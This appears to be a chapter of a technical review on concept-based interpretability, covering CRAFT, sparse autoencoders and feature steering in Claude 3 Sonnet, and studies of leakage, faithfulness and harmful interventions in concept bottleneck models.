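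In the zebra example, suppose the "zebra" logit is 2 times the first number in the activation minus 0.5 times the second. Stripes, at (2, 1), add 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 to the logit, and grass, at (1, 3), adds 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. When the concepts are randomly scaled, the variance each one produces in the logit is proportional to the square of its contribution, which is 12.25 for stripes and 0.25 for grass. The index is therefore 12.25 / 12.5 = 0.98 for stripes and 0.02 for grass. In a real network, concepts can interact, and the index counts an interaction towards every concept involved.

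Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with TCAV's on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in order of importance. The network's output fell faster with the Sobol ranking, so that ranking better identified the concepts the output depended on.

CRAFT also draws a heat map for each concept. This requires the gradient of the concept's strength with respect to each pixel, but the strengths come from an optimisation, so there is no explicit formula to differentiate. CRAFT instead finds the gradient with the implicit function theorem, which uses the equations that hold at the best solution to calculate how that solution shifts when the activation changes slightly.

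One of these maps explains why a classifier labelled an astronaut on the moon a "shovel". CRAFT marked the ground as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and the astronaut's legs as "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow.

Fel and colleagues used a test that Colin and colleagues had designed for heat maps to find out whether such explanations help people. Participants in the test learn to predict a classifier's answers. The table gives the accuracy of participants who saw explanations divided by that of participants who saw none, so 1 means no benefit.

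| Task | Best ordinary heat map | ACE | CRAFT without its heat maps | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Two kinds of fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

On the first task, where the classifier had a bias that participants could discover, CRAFT raised their average accuracy from 62 to 94 percent. The concept heat maps account for part of this gain. On the leaves task, CRAFT's lead over the best ordinary heat map was negligible. On the foxes task, which tested complicated mistakes, people with CRAFT were right 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers, while people without explanations were right 60 percent of the time. Concepts may help most when a single simple concept lies behind many of the classifier's answers.

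### Which of the concepts matter

A concept can be prominent in the activations and still have little effect on the answer. In the zebra example, grass makes up a larger part of the activation than stripes do but adds only 0.5 of the logit's 4 points. The 2023 framework by Fel and colleagues therefore separates concept extraction, which finds *Z* and *D*, from importance estimation, which measures how the output changes with the strengths in *Z*. Any method that scores pixels for a heat map can score concepts instead. Adapting such methods produced seven new importance measures, in addition to TCAV and the Sobol index.

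At the last layer before the output, the second problem has an exact solution. There the logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so a concept's contribution is

strength × (concept direction · class weights)

Fel and colleagues proved that four of the methods borrowed from heat maps always rank concepts in the best possible order at this layer. The formula suggests why TCAV and the Sobol index are not among the four. Because the logit is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same for every picture, so a concept's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Stripes and grass would both score 1. The Sobol index depends on the square of a contribution, so a concept that strongly lowers the logit looks as important as one that raises it just as strongly.

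The proof covers only the part of the activation that *Z* and *D* reproduce, and even PCA left a relative error of 0.54. CRAFT's recursion looks for clearer concepts at earlier layers, but importance estimates became less accurate there.

Scoring concepts for each picture separately can show how a network goes wrong. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 percent of the pictures. When the most important concept was "a pile of round, yellow objects", the network was right only 40 percent of the time. It also mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

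### More concepts than dimensions

CRAFT looks for a small number of directions in pictures of one class. A language model has to handle text as varied as DNA sequences and legal English, and probably has to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in a layer. In a layer of n numbers, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly at right angles and therefore interfere with each other slightly.

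Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five properties of its input into two numbers and then recover all five. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

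Three directions in a plane show why it helps if concepts are usually absent. "Stripes" is (1, 0), "wheels" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "water" is (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. Each concept is read back by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction and replacing a negative result with zero. This replacement, called ReLU, is a standard step in neural networks.

- With stripes alone, the activation is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The reading is exactly right.
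- With stripes and wheels, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reading has the right concepts at half their strength.
- With all three, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). Nothing can be recovered.

Superposition works well if few concepts are present at once. It also works better in larger layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures the interference by computing the dot products between all pairs of directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some concepts.

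All of these results come from toy networks with properties the researchers chose. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their findings would generalise to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores concepts in superposition, finding them requires a dictionary with more directions than the layer has numbers. Each activation can then be described in infinitely many ways as a combination of these directions. In the triangle, (1, 0) equals 1 × stripes, but it also equals 2 × stripes + 1 × wheels + 1 × water, because the three directions add up to zero. A sparse autoencoder is designed to favor the first description, which uses fewer directions.

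It has two parts. For an activation *a*, the encoder computes the strength of each feature *i*:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

â = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here *dᵢ* is the feature's direction, and training also sets *eᵢ*, which detects the feature, and the constants *bᵢ* and *c*. The strengths form a row of *Z* and the directions form *D*. Training leaves the original network unchanged, needs no labels, and minimises

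loss = |a − â|² + λ × (z₁|d₁| + z₂|d₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths. It multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Both descriptions of (1, 0) have a reconstruction error of zero. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for "1 × stripes" and 0.4 for the longer description, so the shorter one has the lower total loss.

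The penalty has two side effects. First, the autoencoder learns to understate strengths, because lowering the strength of stripes from 1 to 0.95 raises the error to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.095, for a lower total of 0.0975. Second, if stripes and wheels always appeared together, the autoencoder would tend to merge them, because a single feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would incur half the penalty of two separate ones.

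Rocchi and colleagues list newer designs that avoid the first side effect by directly limiting the number of active features. TopK keeps the *K* largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU removes strengths below a learned threshold.

More powerful dictionary learning methods search for the best concept strengths for each activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several in *Towards Monosemanticity* but deliberately chose the simple encoder, because it can process billions of activations and has about as much computing power as a layer of the network. A stronger method might extract concepts from the activations that the network itself could never extract.

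### Naming features automatically

A dictionary with thousands of features is too large for people to label by hand. Researchers at OpenAI had worked out an automatic procedure for neurons, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to features:

1. Collect passages of text on which the feature is active.
2. Ask a large language model to describe in a phrase what they have in common.
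3. Give a language model the description and some new text, and ask it to predict how strong the feature is on each token, meaning each word or piece of a word.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths. This is the feature's interpretability score.

The first five features in one of the dictionaries had mixed scores. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a feature for the number 5 scored 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that description was worse than having none.

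On average, features from the early layers of two small language models scored far higher than neurons, random directions or PCA components. This advantage shrank in later layers and was slight in the final one. Over independent component analysis, it had disappeared by about the fifth layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure does not measure. For example, when they removed one feature that was active on apostrophes, the model became less likely to continue with "s", as in "let's".

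The choice of test passages also matters. The original procedure mixed passages where a feature is strongest with random ones, where a sparse feature is usually zero. Even a vague description can tell the two apart. Bricken and colleagues tested passages from the whole range of strengths, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things look consistent if one checks only their strongest responses.

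A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the network uses the feature. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that random dictionaries can score about as well.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied roughly the simplest language model that researchers could not yet explain. It had one layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders of various sizes on 8 billion activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. They excluded 460 features that were never or almost never active, leaving about 3,600.

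One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged 412 samples from 162 of them, across the full range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is so wide that bias is unlikely to explain it, and features also scored higher in the automatic scoring, but ratings from a single team member are weak evidence for a general claim.

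The researchers also checked the descriptions in a way that did not depend on when a feature was active. They gave a language model only a feature's description and had it pick the tokens that the feature makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Nobody would have thought to look for some of the features. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three, an example of what the researchers call feature splitting. The first was active mainly on letters and the second on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. Feature splitting suggests that a dictionary of features has no single correct size, and that a small one may summarize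 a large one.

To estimate how much of the layer the features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model kept 79 percent of the layer's benefit to its predictions. It kept 94.5 percent with an autoencoder that had a weaker penalty and 131,072 features, but that is 256 features for every neuron.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then publicly available. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

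Their best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by fixing the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found a feature for errors in computer code. When they raised its value, Claude made up an error message for a correct program. When they made its value negative, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

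These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect the output as their names suggest. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, and a direction might have effects there that it never has in ordinary use. Setting a feature to zero is a more realistic test. Given "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Claude tends to continue with "sad". Of all the active features, the two that contributed most to choosing "sad" over "happy" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. The features most strongly active on the sentence were less informative and included one for the word "alone" and one for "be" after "want to".

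The dictionary was also far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60 percent of them had a feature, even in the dictionary of 34 million. Common concepts had features, but rare ones didn't. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion active features. Larger dictionaries also wasted more of their features, with about 2 percent never active in the smallest and 65 percent in the largest. A few broader features together can still pick out something that has no feature of its own, such as one city, so failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the information is missing.

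### Back to images

Vision researchers were considering sparse autoencoders by June 2023, when Fel and colleagues listed them in their framework beside clustering, PCA and NMF. Training one works the same way for an image model as for a language model, but naming its features is harder. Rocchi and colleagues point out that a language model's features can often be linked directly to words, whereas in vision people usually have to look at images and decide what a feature represents. This is true of DINOv2, for instance, an image model whose features they describe as recurring visual patterns.

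CLIP is a convenient exception because it places pictures and words in the same space. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used this to build a concept bottleneck model (CBM) from discovered concepts:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of a large collection of web pictures.
2. They compared each feature's direction with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most common English words and named the feature after the closest one.
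3. They kept the features and names fixed and trained a sparse linear classifier on the strengths, one for each dataset.

For one photograph, the strongest concepts included "colorful", "spheres" and "fence", and the model predicted "ball pit".

A label-free CBM works in the opposite order. It starts from GPT-3's list of concepts, some of which may not be visible in images or may be beyond what the network can recognise, whereas Rao and colleagues start from what CLIP already detects. They also used one set of concepts for ImageNet, Places365 and both CIFAR datasets, while a label-free CBM needs a new list and a new concept layer for each dataset. In terms of A ≈ ZD, the two kinds of model differ mainly in where the directions in *D* come from.

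The names also fitted well on pictures from datasets not used to find them. The feature "asleep", for example, picked out sleeping animals of different species. Rao and colleagues chose such examples from features whose directions were close to their names, so they also ran a study with people that included poorer matches. Participants saw the pictures that activated a feature most strongly and judged whether they had something in common and whether the name fitted. They found the features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, but features further from any word were less consistent.

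That distance is a useful warning because the procedure always names a feature after the closest word, even if the feature takes a whole phrase to describe or stands for nothing a person would recognise. Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to improve the names considerably, but it would help only with features that a phrase could describe.

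## Whether concept scores mean what their names say, 2021–2026

A model that names its concepts can mislead people in two ways. Its score for "striped" may not track stripes, which is a failure of concept alignment. Or the score may be accurate but the model may not rely on it to reach its answer, which is a failure of faithfulness. A hybrid concept bottleneck model with accurate concept scores that barely affect its predictions has good alignment and poor faithfulness. A bottleneck of random numbers labeled with concept names has poor alignment even though the answer depends on those numbers, because they are unrelated to the named concepts.

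Researchers often call both properties faithfulness. For example, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful bottleneck as one whose scores match the true concepts, which is concept alignment.

### Information in the decimals

Leakage can occur even when every score looks right. Suppose two bird species are both striped and no other concept on the list tells them apart. A predictor that received only "striped: yes" would have to guess between them. But if the encoder scores the first species at 0.91 and the second at 0.99, the predictor can separate them every time with a threshold of 0.95, even though a person reading the scores would see only that both birds are striped.

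Joint training rewards this. If both species scored 0.99, the usual concept loss, −ln(score), would be 0.01 for every photograph. Lowering the first species' score to 0.91 raises the average concept loss to only about 0.05, while the task loss falls from ln 2, or 0.69, to almost zero because the predictor can now distinguish the species by their scores.

The trick fails when someone intervenes. A birder who looks at the first species and confirms its stripes sets the score to 1. Because this is above 0.95, the model now names the second species, so a true statement about the bird has made a correct answer wrong. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives this as the reason leaky models respond badly to corrections.

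### The first experiments

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck of the knee model to a single concept, one sign of arthritis. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80 on the severity grade, depending on the sign. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so that one number must have carried extra information about the grade. When the encoder learned the concept without seeing the grades, the errors were much closer to those for the true value, which suggested that separate training would solve the problem.

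A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a collection of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder to detect fours and fives. The correct answer was always "no", so the true labels could not help anyone tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities told odd from even with 69 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. The probability of a four reflects how much a digit's shape resembles a four, and that shape also carries information about whether the digit is odd.

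In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model's concept list included only two of them. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gives an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept fairly well.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first, adding a spare unlabelled unit, did not reliably capture the missing concept. The second, training the scores to be uncorrelated, did not separate the concepts, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, if a number is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, its square is uncorrelated with it but completely determined by it.

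Havasi and colleagues tried the more drastic remedy, a model they call a hard CBM, which passes only yes-or-no values to the predictor. The table shows how often each model got all 112 attributes of a CUB bird right at once, and how often it got the species right.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint CBM, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
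| Hard CBM | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard CBM, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

When training put little weight on the concepts, the joint model almost never described a bird correctly but still identified the species of more than four in five birds. On both CUB and a dataset of hospital records, jointly trained models became less accurate as Havasi and colleagues corrected the predicted concepts, while hard models, which use yes-or-no concept values, became more accurate. An autoregressive version of the hard model, which uses earlier concepts to predict each new one, recovered most of the accuracy lost by using hard values. For incomplete concept lists, they added a side channel that the user can switch off.

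Rounding the scores limits leakage but cannot rule it out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than expected. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code.

### Measures of leakage

Later measures mostly use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two kinds of leakage in these terms. With *C* for a concept's true label, *Ĉ* for what the model passes on about it and *Y* for the answer, task leakage occurs when

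I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Suppose two equally common species are both striped, and a model gives one a "striped" score of 0.91 and the other 0.99. The true label gives 0 bits of information about the species, because it is "striped" for both. The scores give 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score for one concept reveals more about a second concept than the first concept's true label does. For example, a "striped" score might also indicate a white throat.

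These quantities are hard to compute for real models because the scores are continuous and may be long vectors, so researchers have to estimate them or find a substitute. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a convenient pattern instead of the intended one, and links it to incomplete concept lists. But in Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept task, the units mixed up the concepts even when the list was complete.

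A simpler check is to train a new linear classifier on only the concept scores a user can see and compare its accuracy with the model's. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did this for an ordinary CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with a vector. They trained each model once on the usual majority-vote labels and once on the original labels for each photograph.

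| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from visible scores |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, majority-vote labels | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| CEM, majority-vote labels | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| CBM, labels for each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| CEM, labels for each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |

When each photograph had its own labels, about 15 percentage points of the CEM's accuracy came from information missing from its visible scores. A classifier trained on the CEM's vectors recovered this information, so the vectors contained it. The CBM's small gaps are harder to interpret because its predictor was trained jointly with the encoder and the new classifier was not.

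The check detects information that bypasses the scores. A small gap does not show that the scores contain only information about the concepts they name, because the new classifier could also use the species information encoded in the scores 0.91 and 0.99.

### Why random concepts can classify well

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1, 1), and someone invents two meaningless concepts with the directions (1, 2) and (3, 1). The scores are the dot products:

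- first score: 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3
- second score: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4

The activation can be recovered exactly from these scores. Its first number is (2 × 4 − 3) / 5 = 1, and its second is (3 × 3 − 4) / 5 = 1. Both formulas are weighted sums of the scores, so a linear predictor can compute them and then apply the original network's last layer. It will be as accurate as the original network without the concepts contributing anything.

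Srivastava, Yan and Weng, who introduced VLG-CBM, proved a general version. As Schmalwasser and colleagues summarise the theorem, the expected error of random concepts falls to zero as the number of concepts approaches the number of values in the activation.

Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that far fewer random scores may be enough to recover the activations, because activations tend not to fill the space available to them. For instance, if the third of three numbers always equals the sum of the other two, two random scores will normally recover all three. They prove that recovery is exact when the activations lie in a flat subspace and there are at least as many random scores as the subspace has dimensions. Real activations lie only roughly in such a subspace.

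The experimental results match the theory. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards that of the unrestricted network as Schmalwasser and colleagues added random concepts. Post-hoc CBMs, label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs built from standard concept lists were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random concepts. The accuracy tables that papers usually present in support of these models are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. A strict limit on the number of concepts per class should make it harder to reach high accuracy with random concepts, because undoing a random mixture generally requires many scores at once.

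### Directions learned from the wrong pictures or labels

To examine the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They trained several post-hoc CBMs to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes, then replaced each model's predictor with the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the model should still classify the objects correctly.

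| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts right | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
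| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures were visible with the models' own predictors. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule scored barely above the 3 percent or so expected from guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Its 85 percent score probably looks good because each picture lacks most of the listed concepts, so "absent" is usually the right answer.

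The second row shows the effect of learning a concept from one kind of picture and applying it to another. "Striped" in a sheet of abstract patterns may look different to the network from "striped" on a small square. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound, which in simplified form is

error on the task ≤ error on the example pictures + ½ × divergence + a term for limited data

The divergence measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of pictures apart from their activations. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, the divergence correlated at above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. It is the most usable of the paper's measures because it needs no concept labels for the task pictures.

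Labelling errors do harm only if they are systematic. Suppose a network responds equally strongly to water in two photographs. A labelling model marks a nonexistent boat in the first (an error of +1) and misses a real one in the second (−1). Weighted by the water response, the errors add up to zero and do not change the learned direction for "boat". If the labelling model instead marks a nonexistent boat in both, the errors add up to 2, and training shifts the "boat" direction towards water. This is why random errors in a quarter of the labels had almost no effect in the table's third row.

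The proposed test is to correlate labelling errors with activations. Grounding DINO scored best, with the lowest average correlation at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues call it the preferable source of labels on this basis, although it gave by far the worst result under the correct rule. The test also requires true concept labels, and anyone who has those could train on them instead.

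### What this means for TCAV

TCAV also learns its directions from example pictures, so it has the same problem. The direction learned from unrelated patterns classified pictures of such patterns with 98 percent accuracy, but its cosine similarity to the true direction was only 0.47, compared with 0.96 for one learned from the task pictures. Testing the direction on more patterns would not have revealed this mismatch. TCAV's significance test would not have revealed it either, because it checks whether a direction gives consistent results, not whether the direction represents the concept it is named after.

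Concepts that appear together in the example pictures cause another error. Suppose stripes contribute (2, 1) in a layer, grass contributes (1, 3), and every example of "striped" is a zebra on grass. The examples then differ from other pictures by roughly (3, 4), so the "striped" direction would be closer to grass (cosine similarity 0.95) than to stripes (0.89).

In layers that preserve the image's spatial layout, a concept direction has separate values for each location, so a direction learned from examples with stripes in the centre can respond weakly to stripes in a corner. Each layer also has its own activation space, so a direction has to be learned separately for each layer, and a result at one layer may not hold at the next.

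Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, built a post-hoc concept bottleneck model for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and checked whether each bird had the attribute named by the concept that contributed most to the model's prediction. Among correctly classified photographs, the bird had that attribute only 55 percent of the time. For example, the top concept for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat".

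Some of these cases may be less absurd than they look. A concept's contribution is its weight times its score, so a negative weight and a negative score give a positive contribution, and the absence of a white throat could count as evidence. This does not explain the location results. Aysel and colleagues drew a heat map for each top concept and checked whether the strongest twelfth of the map covered the relevant body part. It did so 13 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent expected for a region of that size placed at random.

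### Right answers from wrongly learned concepts

A model can learn concepts wrongly and still answer every question correctly, even without leakage. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. For example, every member of a species might have either stripes or a white throat, but not both. An encoder that inverts both concepts will report "striped, no white throat" as "not striped, white throat". Exactly one concept is still present, so the predictor still identifies the species. It also correctly rules out animals with both features or neither, because the encoder only swaps those two cases.

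Measuring accuracy cannot distinguish this encoder from a correct one, but correcting a concept score can. If a birder corrects only the score for "striped", the model is left with two concepts marked as present, and its answer changes from right to wrong.

Concept labels prevent the problem in this example because, if training fixes the meaning of "striped", only the correct meaning of "white throat" will give the right answers. The risk is greatest for models with few concept labels, or with labels that share the same mistake.

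### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heat maps to estimate which parts of a bird image affected each concept score. The "wing pattern" score should depend on the wing, but its heat maps highlighted the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. Because heat maps are unreliable, these results were little more than a reason to investigate further.

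A more direct test is to cover parts of the image, as Raman and colleagues did in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2025). Sinha and Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that the models still gave values for concepts that were completely hidden. Saralajew and colleagues report that, on CUB, covering a region changed the concept accuracy of a CEM and a probabilistic CBM by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the concept was in that region. They also cite a study of label-free CBMs in which scores kept 87 to 90 percent of their value after the researchers deleted the relevant part of the image.

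Saralajew and colleagues' October 2026 audit attributes much of this to the labels. The labels that online workers gave each photograph agree with the majority-vote labels for its species only about 82 percent of the time, partly because workers made mistakes, body parts can be hidden, and birds of the same species differ. Yet CBMs and CEMs match the majority-vote labels about 95 percent of the time. To do so, a model must recognise the species and report its usual attributes, whether or not they are visible.

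In Havasi and colleagues' best result, an autoregressive model got all 112 attributes right for 81.4 percent of the birds and the species right for 81.7 percent. One would expect such similar figures from a model that identifies the species first and then fills in that species' attributes. The attribute values are strictly yes or no, so they can't carry extra information in decimal places, but together they may still be a code for the species.

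To estimate how accurate a model could be using only the visible attributes, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' labels for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier identified species with 37.5 percent accuracy, compared with more than 70 percent for typical CBMs. They treat this as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and yes-or-no values leave out shades of colour that a model can legitimately use. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain all of a gap of over 30 points.

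To find the source of the gap, they limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. The encoder learned only the concepts, and a linear classifier then predicted the species from the scores.

| Region behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
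| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information thus came from outside a small patch. With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy was close to the 37.5 percent reference. Training that model jointly on species and concepts raised species accuracy to 55 percent and lowered concept accuracy to 71 percent, the same trade-off that early work on leakage had described. Changing the patch size meant changing the type of network, so other differences may account for part of the drop. Small patches also can't show a whole wing pattern, so some of the lost information was legitimate.

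Restricting each score to a patch did not ensure that it came from the right patch. For concepts about the head, the score peaked near the head 80 percent of the time. For concepts about the body, it peaked near the body only 18 percent of the time, and usually peaked near the head instead. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and with majority-vote labels the species determines every attribute. Training on labels for each photograph raised the body figure to 46 percent, though tails and legs stayed below 10 percent.

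Finally, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the patch model, the concept's score fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CEM, it fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. But the CEM's predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases, and its concept scores showed almost no reason for those changes.

### The case for and against leakage

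Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect to remove, including Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (ICLR 2026). A score can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, so accurate concepts do not make a layer a bottleneck. A person who corrects such a score may change more than they intended. Researchers have tried to prevent this by restricting what each score can contain. Havasi and colleagues rounded the scores, and Mahinpei and colleagues proposed training that minimises the information concept scores share, at least where the concepts are independent.

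Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop the CEM, argued at the ICML conference the same year that some leakage is necessary because a model without it loses some accuracy when its concept list is incomplete. People cannot foresee every concept that a future task will need, and lists from language models have also been incomplete.

He also doubts that critics have shown leakage to make models uninterpretable, because they rarely define the term in a testable way. He proposes judging models by the accuracy of their answers, the accuracy of their concepts, and whether correcting concepts improves the answers. He considers leakage benign if it damages none of these. To encourage benign leakage, he adds an intervention loss to training, which is the task loss computed with every concept score set to its true value. The model may then use extra information but must also work well when all its concepts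 are corrected.

The argument from incomplete lists is strong, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it for CUB. Two of his other points are weaker. One is that when the list is incomplete, even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions. But if a predictor receives only yes-or-no values that really track the named concepts, those values do explain its prediction, however often it is wrong, though they cannot explain the correct answer.

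He also sets aside the safety objections, such as reliance on spurious patterns, as problems of neural networks in general. But leakage poisoning, which he and his colleagues had measured a year earlier, affects CEMs much more than ordinary CBMs.

### When corrections do harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, tested the idea of benign leakage in October 2026. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. They studied hybrid CBMs, in which extra unlabelled units carry the leaked information, and started from his two conditions for benign leakage:

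- *Sufficiency*: the extra units contain everything in the picture that bears on the answer and is missing from the concepts.
- *Localisation*: information about a listed concept stays in that concept's own score and does not spread to the extra units.

They proved that a model can satisfy the second condition exactly and the first almost exactly, and still perform arbitrarily badly after a correct intervention. The conditions restrict where information is stored, but not how the predictor's output changes when only one part of its input is changed.

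Correcting a concept score can make a correct grade wrong, as a hypothetical knee model shows. The model computes the grade as 2 × bone spurs + *z*, where *z* comes from an extra unit. On blurry X-rays, the encoder tends to score bone spurs at 0.5 when they are clearly present, and *z* has learned to compensate by adding 1. The grade is then 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, which is correct. If a radiologist corrects the bone spur score to 1, *z* does not change and the grade becomes 3, which is wrong.

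The proof is limited because it uses squared error, which can grow without bound, and does not cover a model that meets both conditions exactly. But no trained network is likely to meet them exactly, so the experiments matter more.

Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 CUB attributes each, some more complete than others. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded whether the task loss ever rose above its starting value. A loss above that value after every concept has been corrected is called endpoint harm, while one that occurs along the way is partial harm. Partial harm is probably more relevant in practice because few users would check all 50 concepts.

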